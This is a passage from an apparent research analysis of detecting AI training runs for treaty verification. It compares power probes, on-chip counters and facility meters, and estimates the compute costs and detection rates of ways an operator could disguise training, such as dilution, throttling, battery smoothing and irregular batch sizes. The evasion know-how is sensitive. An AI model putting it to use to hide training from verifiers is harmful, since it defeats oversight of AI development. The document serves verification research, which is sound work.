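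An off-chip sensor avoids this problem because the verifier supplies it, but someone has to install it and keep it safe. Gargiulo and Kulp expect their probe to require access to the hardware and probably continuous monitoring on site. Baker and colleagues estimate that a few standard electricity meters could cover an entire data center, whereas precise measurements of individual chips might require thousands of sensors and changes to server design. In either case, inspectors would have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. The operator would want proof that the devices were not spying on its models.

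The instrument with the best measurements behind it is harder for a verifier to deploy than the other, which has only been tested in simulation.

### What monitoring costs an honest operator

All three detectors hardly slow permitted work, which matters because honest operators would face any slowdown every day. Rahman and Tajdari report that reading the counters does not measurably slow the chip, and a passive probe or meter outside the chip uses none of its computing time. The main costs are equipment, installation and inspections.

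More detailed monitoring can greatly slow the work being monitored. Rahman and Tajdari put the overhead of WAVE, a 2026 system that uses 24 detailed performance counters to identify types of inference, at 1,200–5,300%, which means the work takes 13 to 54 times as long. The profiling tool behind it was designed for debugging, not for constant use. Even spot checks covering just 1% of an operator's work would add 12–53% to the total computing time. Every honest operator would face this slowdown, which is comparable to some of those that disguises impose on evaders.

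### What the policy proposals assumed

Rahman and Tajdari overstate their findings when they write that their results make several earlier monitoring proposals workable if the hardware protects the readings. Those proposals rely on workload detectors to different degrees.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a scheme in which each AI chip occasionally pauses at a random moment and records a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. Inspectors later examine a random sample of chips, and the operator has to produce a training record that accounts for each fingerprint. Shavit assumes that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security, and relies on the inspectors to find the damage. If the operator has 100,000 chips, about 3,000 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run of 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP within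 30 days of its end.

The scheme has a gap that a detector could help fill. AI chips also run climate models and other exempt work, and Shavit saw no straightforward way to tell such jobs from training. Until someone found one, the scheme would have to let operators exempt some of their chips. A detector with 97% accuracy could help inspectors decide which of those chips to inspect more closely. Its results would be weak evidence on their own, especially because some permitted programs have a rhythm much like that of training.

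Baker and colleagues want to use sensors to check the jobs an operator declares. The verifier would compare the power draw and other measurements with what those particular jobs should produce. This is more demanding than telling training from inference, which is only a coarse version of the same check. Baker and colleagues list predicting a job's physical signature as an unsolved research problem, and none of the three detectors attempts it.

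O'Gara and colleagues come closest to assuming what the 2026 studies tested. They treat workload classification as a distinct function of a monitoring system, but in 2025 they still didn't know which signals would be accurate without slowing the chips. The nine counters are much of the answer for undisguised work. But O'Gara and colleagues expected to recognize frontier training partly by the number of chips involved and the pattern of communication among them, and the two detectors with real measurements have been tested on eight chips at most.

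## The cost of cover work, idle time and throttling

The most direct way to disguise training is to do less of it at a time. An operator can mix training with inference, pause it, or slow the chip down, so that any given period contains less evidence of training. Each method also slows training, usually in proportion to the evidence it removes.

Many of a detector's measurements are averages over the window. Suppose one of them would equal T in a window of pure training and I in a window of pure inference. If training fills a fraction a of the window, the measurement comes to about

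a × T + (1 − a) × I

An operator who wants this to be close to *I* has to make *a* small. But if the training steps run at their normal speed, *a* is also the fraction of training speed that remains, so the throughput penalty is 1 − *a*. Halving *a* then removes half of the remaining evidence and half of the remaining speed.

Cover work hides training less effectively when the detector uses measurements other than averages. For example, a detector can use the lowest reading in the window, which a single optimizer update may determine even if the rest of the window is inference.

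Pausing works the same way, with an idle chip's readings in place of I. Equal pauses also slow the rhythm of the steps, and unequal ones spread it over many frequencies. On-chip counters may still reveal a paused run, because its parameters, gradients and optimizer averages normally stay in the chip's memory.

Throttling lowers the power draw and makes every training step take longer, but the forward pass, backward pass and optimizer update still run in the same order. If a lower power draw were enough to hide training, the slowdown would be small. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) describe a Meta data center with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. They projected that cutting each chip's power limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would slow it by only 5%, and that a limit of 900 watts would slow it by 12%. Meta runs these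 chips well below their maximum power so that it can fit more of them into a fixed power supply.

Low power is therefore a poor sign that a chip is doing permitted work. The single-chip detectors already ignore absolute power levels when they distinguish training from inference. To evade them, an operator has to throttle in a way that distorts the shape of the signal, and the computing overhead of doing so is much higher than 5% or 12%.

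### Measured costs and detection rates on single chips

Gargiulo and Kulp tried throttling training and diluting it with decoy inference on all 17 of their models, and list the slowdowns for four. Throttling cut training speed by 39–42%, so training took 64–72% longer. Dilution cut it by 48–56%, so training took 93–128% longer.

They then scored two versions of their detector, one trained only on undisguised work and one also trained on three kinds of disguise, but not the kind being tested. Rahman and Tajdari made a similar comparison with the on-chip counters, but did not measure how much each disguise slowed the work.

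| Disguise | Instrument | Detection rate before training on other disguises | Detection rate after | Throughput penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Probe | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Dilution with inference | Probe | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Clock throttling | Counters | 36% | 98.2% | Not measured |
| Low-utilization training | Counters | 11% | 59.1% | Not measured |
| Dilution with inference | Counters | 52–60% | 87.3% | 40–87% (estimated) |
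| Idle padding, combined with other disguises | Counters | 19–100% | 97.6% | 0–95% (estimated) |

The probe's ranges are 95% intervals across the 17 models, while the counters' ranges cover different versions of the same disguise. The estimated penalties follow from the amounts of inference and idle time that Rahman and Tajdari used.

Against the probe, these disguises look like a bad bargain. Even a detector that had never encountered a disguise flagged most of the throttled and diluted recordings, and a detector trained on other disguises flagged almost all of them. The operator would pay the 64–128% in extra time for the whole run, whereas the verifier only has to collect the extra training examples once. (Gargiulo and Kulp needed 510 recordings of five seconds each.)

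However, the dilution they tested was fairly mild. If the training steps ran at normal speed, a penalty of 48–56% means training still took up about half of the chip's time, so a five-second recording would contain more than two seconds of it. The five-to-one schedule in the earlier example would leave less training in the recording. Gargiulo and Kulp did not measure how detection falls as an operator adds more inference, so the 99–100% figure applies to one level of dilution and is weak evidence about heavier ones.

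Detection using the counters, which update only once a second, is easier to evade, at least on a single chip. Evaders who had studied an earlier version of the detector could often defeat that version, but this knowledge did not help much after Rahman and Tajdari retrained the detector on other attacks of the same kind. The retrained detector caught 87.4% of full fine-tuning diluted with up to 20 times as much inference. When the diluted training ran on several chips at once, the detection rate was 99.6%.

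The retrained detector did worst on low-utilization training, in which the operator keeps the chip's apparent workload low, and missed about 41% of it. A related disguise continually adjusts the workload to hold the chip's readings near a target. The original detector missed it every time, and the retrained one missed it about 20% of the time. Rahman and Tajdari tested only one version of each disguise, so the rates could be quite different for other versions. They report that the detector reached 100% on every disguise once its training examples included that disguise, but a verifier cannot count on having seen the operator's method before.

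### Are the economics "unviable at frontier scale"?

The inference used for dilution can serve real customers, so Rahman and Tajdari's claim that dilution and idle padding are "unviable at frontier scale" is weak for dilution. Idle padding has no such use, and it reduces throughput by the share of time the chip is idle. At 50% idle, the run takes twice as long, and at 95%, the most that Rahman and Tajdari tried, it takes 20 times as long.

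To keep the original speed, the operator would need to increase the number of chips by the same factor. Baker and colleagues' estimate of the cost of replacing H100s works out to $30,000 per chip. For a run on 10,000 H100s, padding at 95% would therefore require another 190,000 chips, costing $5.7 billion. Padding at 50% would require another 10,000, costing $300 million.

The claim is right when an operator heavily pads a run that needs most of its chips for months. If the chips were idle 95% of the time, a four-month run would take more than six and a half years, and the resulting model would probably be obsolete by then.

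Idle time does little to delay an operator with far more chips than the run needs. Ardestani and colleagues estimate that a GB200 trains about 2.4 times as fast as an H100. If all 83,000 GB200s in Meta's data center were idle 95% of the time, they would still do about as much training as 10,000 H100s working constantly. By the arithmetic in Scher and colleagues' treaty proposal, that is enough to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in about 28 hours. The idle time would therefore delay the violation by little more than a day, though a verifier might well ask why such an expensive data center was nearly idle.

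It is also unclear how much padding an operator would need, because the 97.6% detection rate is an average over 11 combinations, with idle fractions from 0 to 95%. If moderate padding worked about as well as heavy padding, training would take about twice as long rather than 20 times as long.

Low-utilization training matters more for the economic argument because the detector misses it much more often. If the chip trained at a quarter of its normal speed, the run would take four times as long. But the actual slowdown in Rahman and Tajdari's test could have been larger or smaller, and without knowing it, nobody can say whether the one disguise that worked well was affordable.

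### Dilution and idle time at the facility meter

The detector in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* follows a rhythm as it drifts, so irregular pauses do not easily defeat it. Kimpson and colleagues inserted random idle time between training steps, which hid at most 24% of five-minute windows from the detector. The setting that hid the most windows made training take 159% longer.

Dilution failed in their simulation, where the tracker flagged every window even when the main training run used only a fifth of the AI load. This result is weaker than it looks, because the rest of the load went to other training and fine-tuning runs, not to inference. With the main run at a fifth, each of the four smaller training runs would have used a tenth of the load, far more than in the permitted case used to set the threshold. Any of them could have triggered the tracker.

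In another simulation, Kimpson and colleagues combined a training run with an equal amount of unrelated work. Three detectors with more elaborate designs recognized every such mixture. Neither test shows whether a facility meter could find a training run hidden among four times as much inference, which is the mixture an operator with many customers could most easily create.

### Filling the pauses

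Idle time and dilution do not change the pattern of power use within each training step. An operator could instead run dummy computation while chips exchange gradients, keeping the power draw high to hide the regular dips that a facility meter could otherwise detect.

Companies already do this to protect the electrical grid. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia (2025), explains that a large training run can make a data center's demand swing by tens or hundreds of megawatts. If the swings match a natural frequency of a generator shaft or a long transmission line, they can build up into oscillations that damage equipment. In a power recording from one large training job, most of the fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second, a range that contains the whole band that Kimpson and colleagues' tracker searches.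 Engineers protecting the grid are therefore trying to remove the same signal that a verifier would want to measure.

The best estimates of how much filling slows computing come from Choukse and colleagues and from Ardestani and colleagues. Choukse and colleagues built software that runs matrix multiplications whenever the chip's activity drops, and it slowed training by less than 5%. It also occupied a considerable number of ordinary processor cores, which checked the chip's activity every millisecond. Meta uses a simpler method that does not need these readings, and Ardestani and colleagues measured a performance loss of less than 3%. At these upper bounds, the same work would take about 5.3% longer with the first method and 3.1% longer with the second.

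Kimpson and colleagues also measured the overhead of filling, but in a run that already contained random idle time. Their figures include the overhead from that idle time, which was 159% without any filling, so they are very loose upper bounds on the overhead of filling itself. The measurements from Microsoft and Meta are much more informative.

Filling also uses electricity. Choukse and colleagues simulated a feature of the GB200 that stops the chip's power from falling below a chosen floor. With the floor at 90% of the chip's rated power, energy use rose by 10.5%. For a data center that draws a steady 150 megawatts and pays 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would raise the annual electricity bill of $131 million by about $14 million, which is small compared with the cost of the chips.

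The amount of computing that filling would use is much more certain than whether it would hide a run. Kimpson and colleagues' tracker detected the run at every setting they simulated. This is surprising because the settings included complete filling, which should leave the main run with almost no regular rhythm. The tracker may have detected some other feature of the simulated load, such as random differences in power from one step to the next, and a real filled load might not have that feature.

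Ardestani and colleagues report the opposite result from a real cluster, where the pulses from training disappeared from the power readings when Meta's software was running. But the routine readings they describe are one-second averages, which are nearly useless for finding the training rhythm even when nothing fills the pauses. If the published trace came from those readings, a faster meter might still have shown a rhythm.

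The GB200's built-in feature is less thorough. Its floor cannot be set above 90% of rated power, and brief peaks can still reach 110%, so Choukse and colleagues warn that power can still fluctuate by at least 20% of the rated level. That is not much less than the 30% drop in Kimpson and colleagues' model of undisguised training.

Filling the pauses therefore takes far less compute than the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested, and it could work against a facility meter. It should help less against a probe or on-chip counters, because the backward pass and the optimizer update still happen, but no one has tested either detector against it.

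### Storing energy to flatten the load

A battery or a large capacitor can smooth the power draw without wasting much energy. It charges while the chips exchange gradients and discharges while they compute, so a meter on the grid side records a steadier load. Training still runs at full speed.

The amount of energy involved is surprisingly small. Suppose each step lasts t seconds, the chips compute for a fraction h of that time, and their power falls by S during the rest. To flatten the load completely, the battery has to move

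S × h × (1 − h) × t

of energy in every step. In *EasyRider*, Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) give the example of a 50,000-chip training job that draws 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating. If each step takes one second and computing takes up 70% of it, the battery moves 28 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 5.9 megajoules, or about 1.6 kilowatt-hours, for the entire job. The expensive part is equipment that can absorb or deliver many megawatts within a fraction of a second. Slower events, such as saving a copy of the model or starting and stopping the run, need much more stored energy.

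Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype for about $3,500 in parts, or $0.35 per watt. At that rate, the parts for a rack of GB200 chips would cost less than 1.25% of the rack's estimated $3.7 million price, and those for a 150-megawatt data center would cost about $52 million. In a test on a small server with two old graphics chips, the prototype used 19% less energy than a system that filled the low-power periods with dummy computation.

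Kimpson and colleagues list battery wear among the costs, and *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) warns that repeated charging and discharging can shorten a battery's life. Jensen and colleagues' projections suggest that wear need not be serious, because the battery would outlast most AI chips. Their battery used less than 1% of its capacity in each cycle, and an aging model predicted that it would last about 60 years with one recorded workload and about a decade with a more demanding one.

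Power smoothing that satisfies a grid operator may still leave a rhythm that a verifier can detect. The *EasyRider* prototype limits changes in the power it draws to 10% of the rack's maximum per second. Based on its control equation, it should shrink a once-a-second swing by a factor of about 63. That would cut the training swing in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation from roughly 255 watts to about 4, which is the typical random error in one meter reading. But the tracker combines 320 readings in each 16-second frame, so it might still detect a rhythm of that size. This is a rough calculation. Kimpson and colleagues tested the tracker against equipment that suppresses a narrow band of frequencies, but not against broad smoothing.

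An operator trying to hide training could also smooth its load more than any grid operator requires. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) describes controlling large batteries for high-quality smoothing as an open challenge. But no obvious physical barrier prevents it, and Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough energy store could remove the signal entirely. Their conclusion that hiding from a power meter is expensive therefore applies only when the operator cannot put such a store between the chips and the meter.

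### Moving the meter closer to the chips

Kimpson and colleagues point out that a verifier can counter energy storage by installing a meter between the storage and the chips, where the load has not yet been smoothed. A meter on the storage itself would also work, because a battery has to charge and discharge at the same rhythm as the training to cancel it, and that rhythm shows in the battery's power flow.

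This is easy if the store is a single large battery beside the building, but harder if there is a small one in every rack, where the engineers want to put them. Choukse and colleagues conclude that the rack is the best place, partly because storage farther upstream leaves equipment inside the building exposed to the power swings. Jensen and colleagues designed their system for individual racks or rows. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a survey of data center power systems, describes both arrangements, with local units absorbing the sharpest changes and central ones balancing the load over longer periods.

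Meta's data center has five buildings, each with four halls, and each hall has three main switchboards. A verifier could cover the whole site with about 60 meters at the switchboards. With 36 GB200 chips in each rack, 83,000 chips fill about 2,300 racks, so metering every rack would take nearly 40 times as many meters. The verifier could check a random sample of racks instead, but it would have to make sure the operator did not know in advance which ones. If the battery sits inside the rack, the meter also has to go inside, on the wiring between the battery and the chips.

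Moving the power meter from outside the building to next to the chips does not help against filling, because dummy computation during the pauses in training keeps the chips' own power draw steady. The verifier would instead need a detector that can recognize training from something other than the pauses, such as the optimizer update.

### Telling innocent smoothing from disguise

A steady load proves little, because operators have good reasons to want one. Nvidia says power plants can take one to 90 minutes to respond when demand suddenly rises. According to Jensen and colleagues, worries about the instability that training can cause have already led to the rejection of some new data centers. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) cites guidance for AI data centers that lists software, smoothing in the chip and rack-level storage as possible remedies. The guidance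 also suggests that limits on oscillating demand may become a condition of connecting to the grid. An agreement that banned smoothing could therefore force operators to choose between complying with it and meeting the utility's requirements.

Some methods would weaken the rhythm in power use with almost no loss of computing time. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* proposes delaying the start of training jobs by a few seconds so that their power swings partly cancel. This helps only when a site runs several jobs rather than a single large one.

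The innocent explanation is less convincing at a data center that runs only inference. The grid problem comes mainly from thousands of chips pausing together, which is much less likely when servers are answering separate requests. The site could still have smoothing equipment, because the operator may have built it for training before the agreement took effect, and the GB200 has a built-in power floor. But an operator who uses 10% more electricity to keep the load flat should be able to say which grid requirement makes that necessary, and a verifier can ask the utility whether the requirement exists.

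## The cost of irregular batches and step timing

An operator could make the power swings of training irregular instead of smoothing them away. If the intervals between the chips' shared pauses vary enough, the swings are as large as before but no longer form the rhythm that a facility tracker looks for.

Suppose a run takes one step a second, so that each 16-second frame the facility tracker analyzes contains 16 swings. If the steps are equally long, the swings reinforce one another at a single frequency and produce a sharp peak. If the timing of the steps is completely random, the swings partly cancel, and the peak is about 16 times weaker.

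Gradual changes of pace do not blur the rhythm, because the tracker can follow a drifting peak. To blur it, an operator has to make each step very different from the one before, either by pausing for random periods or by varying the amount of work in each step. Kimpson and colleagues tested both methods in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*.

### Random pauses

Random pauses hid at most 24% of five-minute windows from the tracker, and hiding that many added 159% to the training time. More pausing added 375% and hid only 12% of windows. Gradual changes of pace hid at most 3% of windows, even when they added 356%.

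Part of the reason is that pauses can lengthen a step, but a step can't take less time than its computation. An operator who wants some steps to be shorter than average and others longer must therefore slow the average step. The 159% includes this slowdown. Another schedule might need less of it, so the figure applies to one way of pausing and is not a lower limit for all of them.

Pausing should have no learning cost, because the model still receives the same batches in the same order.

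### Varying the work in each step

An operator can avoid the idle time by using gradient accumulation and varying how many small batches the chips process before each optimizer update. Step length then varies while the chips keep training. When Kimpson and colleagues varied the work this way on a single A100, training speed changed by less than 1%.

The tracker missed many windows only when the variation was extreme, with some steps many times as long as others. One form of variation hid 55% of windows, but the model needed 267% more training tokens to reach the same loss. A second form hid 73% and needed 93% more tokens, or 81% after retuning. The second form needed fewer extra tokens because it kept the average amount of work per update the same. The first form raised that average, so the model received far fewer updates from the same number of tokens.

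Milder variation hid at most 5% of windows.

| Disguise | Windows hidden from the tracker | Extra time per token | Extra tokens | Total time on the same chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pauses, most effective setting | 24% | 159% | None expected | 2.6 times |
| Extreme variation, first form | 55% | About 0% | 267% | 3.7 times |
| Extreme variation, second form | 73% | None expected | 93% (81% retuned) | 1.9 times (1.8 retuned) |
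| Milder variation | At most 5% | About 0% | Not measured | Not known |

The gap between 5% and 55% is large, and Kimpson and colleagues report only one version of the second form. Nobody knows the lowest learning cost of a variation that would hide, say, half of the windows, but it could be well below 81%.

Kimpson and colleagues did not time the second form, so the zeros in the table rest on their reasoning that it should not slow the chips, because it never leaves them idle and makes the same number of updates per token as honest training. The 267% measured for the first form on one chip may overstate the cost on a real cluster, where an operator who updates less often also exchanges gradients less often. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), the source of the simulated training power, puts the computing phase at 55–80% of each step, which leaves 20–45%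 for communication and similar delays. Exchanging gradients less often would save some of that time and offset part of the 267%.

### Why uneven steps waste tokens

Irregular batches make learning less efficient because the value of a training token depends on how many other tokens share its update. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) provides the standard model of this effect.

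Let G be the true gradient, which would require averaging over all possible training data. A batch of B examples gives only an estimate of G, with a random error whose variance is proportional to 1/B. If the optimizer takes a step of size ε along this estimate, the loss falls on average by about

ε|G|² − ½ε² [ GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B ]

Here H describes how the loss curves, and Σ describes how much the gradient varies from one example to another. The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the loss from overshooting, which is greater for small batches because some of the movement is in random directions. Choosing the best ε for each batch size gives

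progress per step = (largest possible progress) × B/(B + N)

where N = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG) is called the gradient noise scale. When B equals N, a step makes half as much progress as it would with a perfect gradient.

Progress per token is proportional to 1/(B + N), so it always falls as the batch grows. The fall is slight while B is much smaller than N, because doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step. Once B is much larger than N, the gradient is already accurate and doubling the batch adds almost no progress.

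For example, let N be 14, counted in the small batches that the chips accumulate. This is about what Kimpson and colleagues measured in their experiment. Compare two steps of 8 with one step of 2 and one of 14, which use the same 16 small batches in total:

- Steady: 8/22 + 8/22 = 0.727
- Uneven: 2/16 + 14/28 = 0.625

The steady steps make 0.727/0.625 = 1.16 times as much progress, so the uneven run needs about 16% more tokens to make the same progress. The step of 2 uses its tokens more efficiently than a step of 8 would, but seven eighths of the tokens go into the step of 14, where each contributes less.

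Raising the average batch size wastes tokens even if every step is the same size. With N still at 14, steady steps of 16 take (16 + 14)/(8 + 14) = 1.36 times as many tokens as steady steps of 8. The first form of extreme variation wastes tokens in both ways.

The waste depends on batch size relative to N. If N were 140 instead of 14, mixing batches of 2 and 14 would take only 3% more tokens than using constant batches of 8.

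### The price depends on the detector

The overheads of 93% and 267% are for evading one particular tracker. Against a simpler detector, the same method can add much less overhead. Kimpson and colleagues also scored two tests that look for a peak at one fixed frequency. Varying the work per step hid up to 88% of windows from the better of these tests without reducing throughput. Random pauses also hid up to 88%, but took 159% more time.

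The 88% may still involve some loss, because uneven steps can waste tokens. Kimpson and colleagues measured the effect on learning only for extreme variation. If a fixed-frequency test also misses mild variation, the operator might need only a few percent more tokens, or some tens of percent. The operator may not have to vary the timing deliberately, because a natural drift of just 0.1 cycles per second cut one fixed-frequency test's detection rate to 59%.

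A verifier can also make training harder to hide without buying a better meter. The tracker scores only the best path through the frequencies. When Kimpson and colleagues added up the evidence from every possible path, the share of windows hidden by the first form fell from 55% to 39%. For the second form, it fell from 72% to 64% (the 72% differs slightly from the earlier 73% because these are new simulations). The improvement needs only different software, so a verifier who keeps old readings could rescore them years later, and the operator has to plan for detectors that do not exist yet.

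Irregular steps may do little to hide training from instruments that detect other traces. Rahman and Tajdari tried disrupting the timing of steps, varying the load at random and restructuring gradient accumulation. A detector that read on-chip counters and was trained on other disguises caught every case. Even the version trained only on undisguised work caught 91–100%, which is not surprising because the detector did not rely on the rhythm of the steps. But Rahman and Tajdari did not measure how much extra computing these disguises require, and they tested only one version each of the first two and three of the last. Their versions may have been milder than the variation that hid training from the facility tracker.

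It is unclear whether irregular steps would hide training from a probe on a chip's power cables, because none of the four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested varies the real work per step. The backward pass still happens, which should help the probe detect training. But the probe's detector relies heavily on the optimizer update, and a five-second recording made during an unusually long step could miss it. Irregular steps might therefore hide training in some recordings and leave it as easy to recognize as before in others.

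A claim such as "hiding training requires 93% more compute" is incomplete without stating the detector and the share of windows hidden. The figure also applies only to single windows, and a verifier who watches a long run gets many chances to detect the training.

### How far to trust the learning costs

The learning penalties come from a 30-million-parameter model trained on 400 million tokens, using only about 7 × 10^16 FLOP. A run at the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty text would be about 14 million times larger.

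Kimpson and colleagues ran each schedule with three random seeds. The results were 267 ± 33% for the first form and 93 ± 6% for the second, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Using different seeds doesn't show whether the results would be similar for another dataset or a much larger model.

The formula does not fit the experiment well, which makes it a weak basis for extrapolation. For the first form it predicts 163% more tokens, but the measured increase was 267%. Kimpson and colleagues give no prediction for the second form, but applying their formula to it gives about 24%, while they measured 93%. The formula correctly predicts an increase for both forms and a larger one for the first, but something else must account for most of the second form's increase.

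One possible explanation is the learning rate. The formula assumes the best learning rate for each batch, whereas the disguised runs used the same learning-rate schedule whatever the batch size. However, when Kimpson and colleagues adjusted the learning rate to each step's batch size, the computing cost of the second form rose to 116%. Another possible explanation is the optimizer. The formula describes a simple optimizer with no memory, but the experiment used AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and so mixes information from small and large batches.

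McCandlish and colleagues refer to "many unfounded assumptions" in the derivation, but they found the noise scale a useful guide in practice. Across eight tasks, from recognizing digits to playing the video game Dota 2, it predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. That is accurate enough to choose a batch size for a first attempt, but not to tell a 24% penalty from a 93% one.

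The unexplained part of the overhead matters for policy because an operator with a strong research team might be able to remove it. Retuning a few ordinary training settings brought the 93% overhead down to 81%. Kimpson and colleagues did not retune the first form, so its 267% overhead could be well above what a careful operator would incur. They also describe their search over schedules as limited. This suggests that the measured overheads reflect a modest effort to reduce them, and that the minimum may be lower.

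### Larger models and longer runs

The noise scale rises as a model improves. When the loss is high, most examples push the parameters in the same direction, so a small batch gives a good estimate of the gradient. Later, what the model has left to learn varies more from example to example, so the useful batch size grows.

*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the noise scale in 178 training runs of language models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters. Models of all sizes had roughly the same noise scale at the same training loss, so a larger model ends with a larger noise scale mainly because it reaches a lower loss. The well-tuned runs ended with noise scales of about 0.5 to 1 million tokens.

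If the batches stay the same, a higher noise scale N lowers the learning cost of irregular steps. For the first form of extreme variation, the cost predicted by Kimpson and colleagues falls from 184% to 53% as N rises from 8 to 128 small batches. But if the operator enlarges the batches in proportion to N, the formula gives the same learning cost at every noise scale.

Operators have good reason to use larger batches, which need fewer sequential updates and can be spread over more chips, so the run finishes sooner. In McCandlish and colleagues' model, the number of updates needed is proportional to 1 + N/B. Cutting the batch from N to N/4 raises this value from 2 to 5, so the run needs 2.5 times as many updates, although it uses about 38% fewer tokens. An operator who could accept the extra updates might vary the steps with little loss in learning efficiency, but would find it harder to keep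 a very large cluster busy.

How much room there is depends on the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches noticeably waste tokens. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured it directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They took saved copies of two partly trained models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. They then found the largest batch size that did not end with a worse loss than the smaller ones. This critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and leveled off at around 17 million tokens for both models. The noise scale is only a rough guide to the critical batch size, and in these experiments it was lower by orders of magnitude.

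Aach and colleagues also found that the noise scale understates the critical batch for language models, but by much less. The results differ partly because the two groups define the critical batch differently. Merrill and colleagues test whether the loss recovers after a change of batch size, while Aach and colleagues look for the point where the extra work exceeds 20%. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a guide to training large language models, treats the noise scale as a useful intuition rather than an exact estimate.

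If the critical batch size is many millions of tokens, a frontier operator might be able to vary its batch size considerably and still stay below it. Some evidence suggests that changing the batch size does no harm in itself. Merrill and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model and doubled the batch size twice during training, as the critical batch size grew. The model reached a slightly better loss than the original run with 43% fewer updates.

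But two planned doublings are very different from a change at every step. Merrill and colleagues expected the loss to jump after each doubling, because the optimizer's running averages have to adjust, and they gave the model time to recover. A run with constantly changing steps wouldn't have that time. This may account for some of the extra compute that the formula misses in the small experiment, though nobody has tested it.

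Based on this evidence, I think extreme variation in a frontier run could plausibly make learning less efficient, raising the compute needed by anywhere from a few percent to more than 100%. The existing experiments do not show which end of that range is more likely.

The rhythm may also be different at that scale. The tracker searches for steps lasting between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds. Jensen and colleagues describe the power of large clusters as dropping every few seconds at the end of a training step, so some undisguised runs may already be too slow for the search. An operator could also slow the rhythm deliberately by using larger steady batches. Going from steps of 8 to steps of 32 would take about 109% more tokens if N is 14, but only 16% more if N is 140. The verifier could respond by searching lower frequencies as well, which requires longer frames and probably longer windows.

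### Training that is not synchronized

All of these costs are relative to ordinary synchronized training. Kimpson and colleagues deliberately exclude runs that abandon it, which are becoming more practical.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a method that divides the chips into groups, each training its own copy of the model. The groups send pieces of their parameters to a central program, which combines them without waiting for every group, so a slow or broken group doesn't hold up the others. The resulting models performed about as well as those from standard training.

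Here the lack of synchronization makes training faster. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, dividing the chips into 16 separate groups kept 86% of the cluster doing useful work, compared with 40% for a single group. With 150,000 chips the difference was smaller, 99% compared with 88%. An operator could therefore adopt the method for ordinary engineering reasons, and its power draw would become less regular as a side effect.

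The groups' power swings would partly cancel at the facility meter. If 16 equal groups pause at unrelated times, their combined swing is typically four times that of one group, instead of the 16 times it would be if they all paused together. The 30% drop in the simulated training load would shrink to roughly 7 or 8% of the total. But the chips within each group still work in step, so a meter covering only that group's part of the building should pick up that group's full swing. Nobody has published power measurements from such a run.

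Kimpson and colleagues simulated one "asynchronous" run, whose rhythm drifts and slips, with no other load behind the meter. Two detectors that relied mostly on rhythm caught it in 47% and 59% of windows, while a third, which used the shape of the power signal, caught it in every window. This is a hopeful result for verifiers, because irregular timing does not remove the drops in power. Jensen and colleagues report that large clusters can lose 80–95% of their load within a fraction of a second, which is unlikely to happen in an inference cluster handling separate users' requests. But the third detector was trained on the same simulation that produced the test, and a single run with an unsteady rhythm is a poor substitute for many groups working independently.

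Reinforcement learning is changing in a similar way. A synchronous system alternates between generating answers and training on them. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does both at once, which made its training steps 2.4 times as fast as those of a comparable synchronous system. A facility using it would constantly run real inference alongside training. No published test shows how well a facility meter would detect that mixture. An operator who already chose the system for speed would use no extra computing to get whatever concealment it provides.

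## The cost of restricting which operations training uses

Cover work and irregular timing leave the operations in a training step unchanged. An operator could instead change those operations to look more like inference, which has no backward pass or optimizer update. The operator could update fewer parameters, split the same update into pieces with inference in between, or avoid the backward pass by training without exact gradients.

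The update is the easier of the two operations to detect, at least with a probe on the chip's power cables. In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, the current is fairly flat during the forward and backward passes, then dips and fluctuates more slowly during the update.

### Splitting the update

Gargiulo and Kulp tested one disguise that splits the update and another that trains a LoRA adapter between long stretches of inference. They list slowdowns for four of their 17 models, all measured against full fine-tuning.

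| Model | Split update: throughput penalty | Extra time | Adapter among inference: throughput penalty | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 55.8% | 126% | 69.3% | 226% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.7% | 121% | 64.7% | 183% |
| Qwen3 14B | 34.1% | 52% | 61.9% | 162% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.1% | 39% | 33.8% | 51% |

Splitting the update did not make training harder to detect. A detector trained only on undisguised work flagged every recording of training with split updates, compared with 94–100% of recordings of undisguised training. The model should learn as much as before, since it still gets the whole update, but the operator waits 39–126% longer for it. Gargiulo and Kulp tried only one way of splitting, and another might do better. It would still have to hide the same total memory traffic, and the backward pass would be just as visible.

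### Training an adapter among inference

A LoRA adapter has few parameters, so its update is short. In the disguised runs, the update took up about 1% of each five-second recording. The detector trained only on undisguised work caught 30–74% of these recordings, and the one trained on the other three disguises caught 48–88%. This disguise was the only one of the four that often escaped the second detector.

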